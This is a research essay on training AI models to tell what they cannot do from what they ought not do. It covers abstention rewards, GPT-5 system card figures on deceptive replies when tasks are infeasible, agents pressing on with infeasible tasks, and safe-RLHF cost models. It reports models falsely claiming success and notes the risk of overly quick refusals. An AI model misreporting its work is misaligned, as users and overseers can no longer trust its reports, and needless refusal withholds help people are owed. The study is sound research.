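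The reward trains a model to spot defective questions but discourages it from admitting its own ignorance. Let q be the probability that the question has an answer, p the chance of answering it correctly if so, and c the chance of correctly explaining why it has none if not. Answering earns qp on average, and abstaining earns (1 − q)(0.3 + 0.7c) − q. When the question certainly has an answer (q = 1), as with the question about the time of the widow's husband's funeral, a guess with no chance of being right earns 0, while "I don't know" earns −1. On such questions, a policy trained on this reward should always guess, whereas one trained by Mohamadi and colleagues' method with λ at 10 should guess only if it is at least 91% sure.

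The reward for explanations would be easy to adapt. A reply that declines to make the condolence call could earn 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for explaining that the assistant has no phone. For the threatening call, the 0.7 would go to a reply that objects to the threat. A bare "I can't help with that" would earn only 0.3 in either case.

### Impossible tasks for agents

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning model on tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with no network access or the wrong hardware. In others, OpenAI disabled a web browser, made it return errors, or removed an image that the user asked about.

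| Test | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browser | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

These are large improvements in the behaviour that the condolence call requires. The two models differ in many other ways, so the table can't show how much the new reward contributed. All four tests also involve an obstacle, so a model that was too quick to say it couldn't do something would score well on them. OpenAI was still running its tests for deceptive behaviour in 2026, as its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking shows.

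Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, found a cheap way to make tasks infeasible:

1. Have three strong models complete a task with a fixed set of tools.
2. Find the tools that every successful attempt used.
3. Remove those tools and give the task to the model being tested.

The 2,327 original tasks yielded 1,036 infeasible ones. Two people checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% of them could not be completed with the remaining tools. The instructions told each of nine models to decide whether the task was feasible before starting and to stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate, wrongly continuing on 23.5% of the infeasible tasks, while a small Qwen model did so on 73.9%. Larger Qwen models usually did better than smaller ones, but the largest Llama model did much worse than the next size down. In its records, it tried alternatives and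 offered partial answers instead of stopping.

Models wrongly continued much less often when one planned the task and another carried it out, and the best pair did so on only 2.6% of tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that planning forces a model to list the tools it needs before it begins. A planner that stopped every task would score zero on this measure, so developers also need to check how many of the original tasks the pair completes.

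The models sometimes gave a final answer without calling any tool. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models remembered answers from public datasets. If an agent can answer from memory, the task is feasible for it even without the tool. A condolence call is a better test case because making one requires a tool, whatever the agent remembers.

The procedure could supply training pairs for the crossed dataset, since each task comes in two versions that differ only in whether the critical tool is available. The tasks are everyday ones like changing a flight, so somebody would have to write wrongful counterparts, such as using a stolen card to buy the same ticket.

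### A reward and a limit

Dai and colleagues asked separate questions and also trained separate models on the answers. Their *reward model* learns only from the helpfulness rankings. Their *cost model* learns from the harmlessness rankings and from labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe based on 14 categories of harm.

The safe-or-unsafe label gives the cost model a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Training treats each unsafe reply as more harmful than an imaginary borderline reply with a cost of 0, and each safe reply as less harmful. A cost of 2 therefore means the reply is unsafe with probability sigmoid(2), or about 0.88, and a cost of −2 means it is safe with the same probability.

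The policy then learns to

maximise average reward, provided that average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the algorithm maximises reward minus m times cost and keeps adjusting m. If the average cost breaks the limit, m rises and harm matters more. Once the policy is comfortably within the limit, m falls.

After three rounds, human evaluators judged 2.45% of the model's replies harmful, down from 53.08%, and also found the model much more helpful. Part of that gain came from adding prompts on which earlier versions had failed. In a fairer comparison, Dai and colleagues labelled the first round's replies with a single overall preference and trained on that. Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate models. Seven fixed values of m also gave worse results than the adjustable one.

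The limit applies only to the average. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the tenth reply is almost certainly harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method doesn't guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit, and replaces that limit with one that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which is closer to what a ban on threats requires.

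OpenAI's safe completions similarly aim to be as helpful as the safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two models that differ only in their safety training, one taught to refuse and the other to give safe completions. OpenAI reports that training on safe completions improved both safety and helpfulness.

Training separate reward models also keeps one judgment from crowding out the other. Tanwar and Atanasova found that a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together often did worse than specialised ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the dataset behind an early version of the method, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and the safety label, which is some evidence that the separation works. But developers have to run both models during training, and a single policy still has to learn from both. Son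 and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that what the policy learns about one kind of refusal can still affect the other.

The method separates helpfulness from harmlessness, so it would need adapting to separate feasibility from permissibility. A cost model for wrongness could learn from answers to the second annotator question. Feasibility would have a separate score, f, defined as the probability that the act succeeds if the assistant tries it.

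The two judgments should be separated first and then combined where they belong together, since what an assistant ought to do depends on what it can do.

| What the reply does | Does feasibility affect the score? | Does permissibility affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims to have made a call | Yes | No |
| Fails to make the condolence call | Yes | Yes |
| Threatens the widow | No | Yes |

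If the penalty for neglecting a call that the assistant could certainly make is d points, the penalty for neglecting one with feasibility f can be f × d. That is zero without a phone and 0.6d with a line that connects six times in ten. Because f assumes that the assistant tries, a policy can't reduce the penalty by making less effort. The penalty for making a threat isn't reduced either, because a bad line doesn't excuse a threat.

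### Whether a labelled score measures what it says

A score labeled "feasibility" may measure something else. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, illustrates this problem. It produces 19 named scores, including helpfulness, honesty and safety, and a small network weights them based on the prompt.

*Helpful or Safe?* uses the reward model ArmoRM to examine UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. UltraFeedback's original ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but developers often train on a version that reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The study rescored 500 random pairs. ArmoRM's overall score agreed with the labels on 74.6% of the pairs, and another general reward model agreed on 73.0%. ArmoRM's safety score agreed on only 45.2%.

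The study interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness over safety. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Most ordinary requests raise no safety issue, and on those a safety score should agree with the labels about half the time. The actual agreement is only 24 pairs below half. This shortfall could also mean that the safety score partly measures caution or brevity, which annotators looking for a full answer would dislike.

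A better test compares replies that differ in one quality but are similar in the others. An informal audit of ArmoRM did this with about 200 pairs of replies that people had rated clearly different in helpfulness but similar in correctness, coherence, complexity and length. The helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful reply in 67% of pairs, and the safety score was higher for it in 71%, a difference that could easily be chance. A score that measured only safety should have favored the more helpful reply about 50% of the time, unless the more helpful replies also happened to be safer. The safety score was right on 87% of pairs about dangerous requests and 95% of pairs about offensive ones, so it does measure safety, along with something else.

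The crossed requests would allow the same kind of test for feasibility and wrongness.

| Change to the request | Feasibility score | Wrongness score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a phone to the condolence call | Should rise | Should stay the same |
| Add a phone to the threatening call | Should rise | Should stay the same |
| Turn condolences into threats | Should stay the same | Should rise |

The comparisons are across prompts, so both scores need a meaningful zero like the cost model's. Suppose that adding the phone raises the feasibility score by 4 and the wrongness score by 0.2, while turning condolences into threats raises the wrongness score by 5 and the feasibility score by 0.3. Each score would then mostly track the judgment it is named for. If adding the phone instead lowered the threatening call's wrongness score by 3, the reward model would have been treating the missing phone as part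 of what made the threat wrong.
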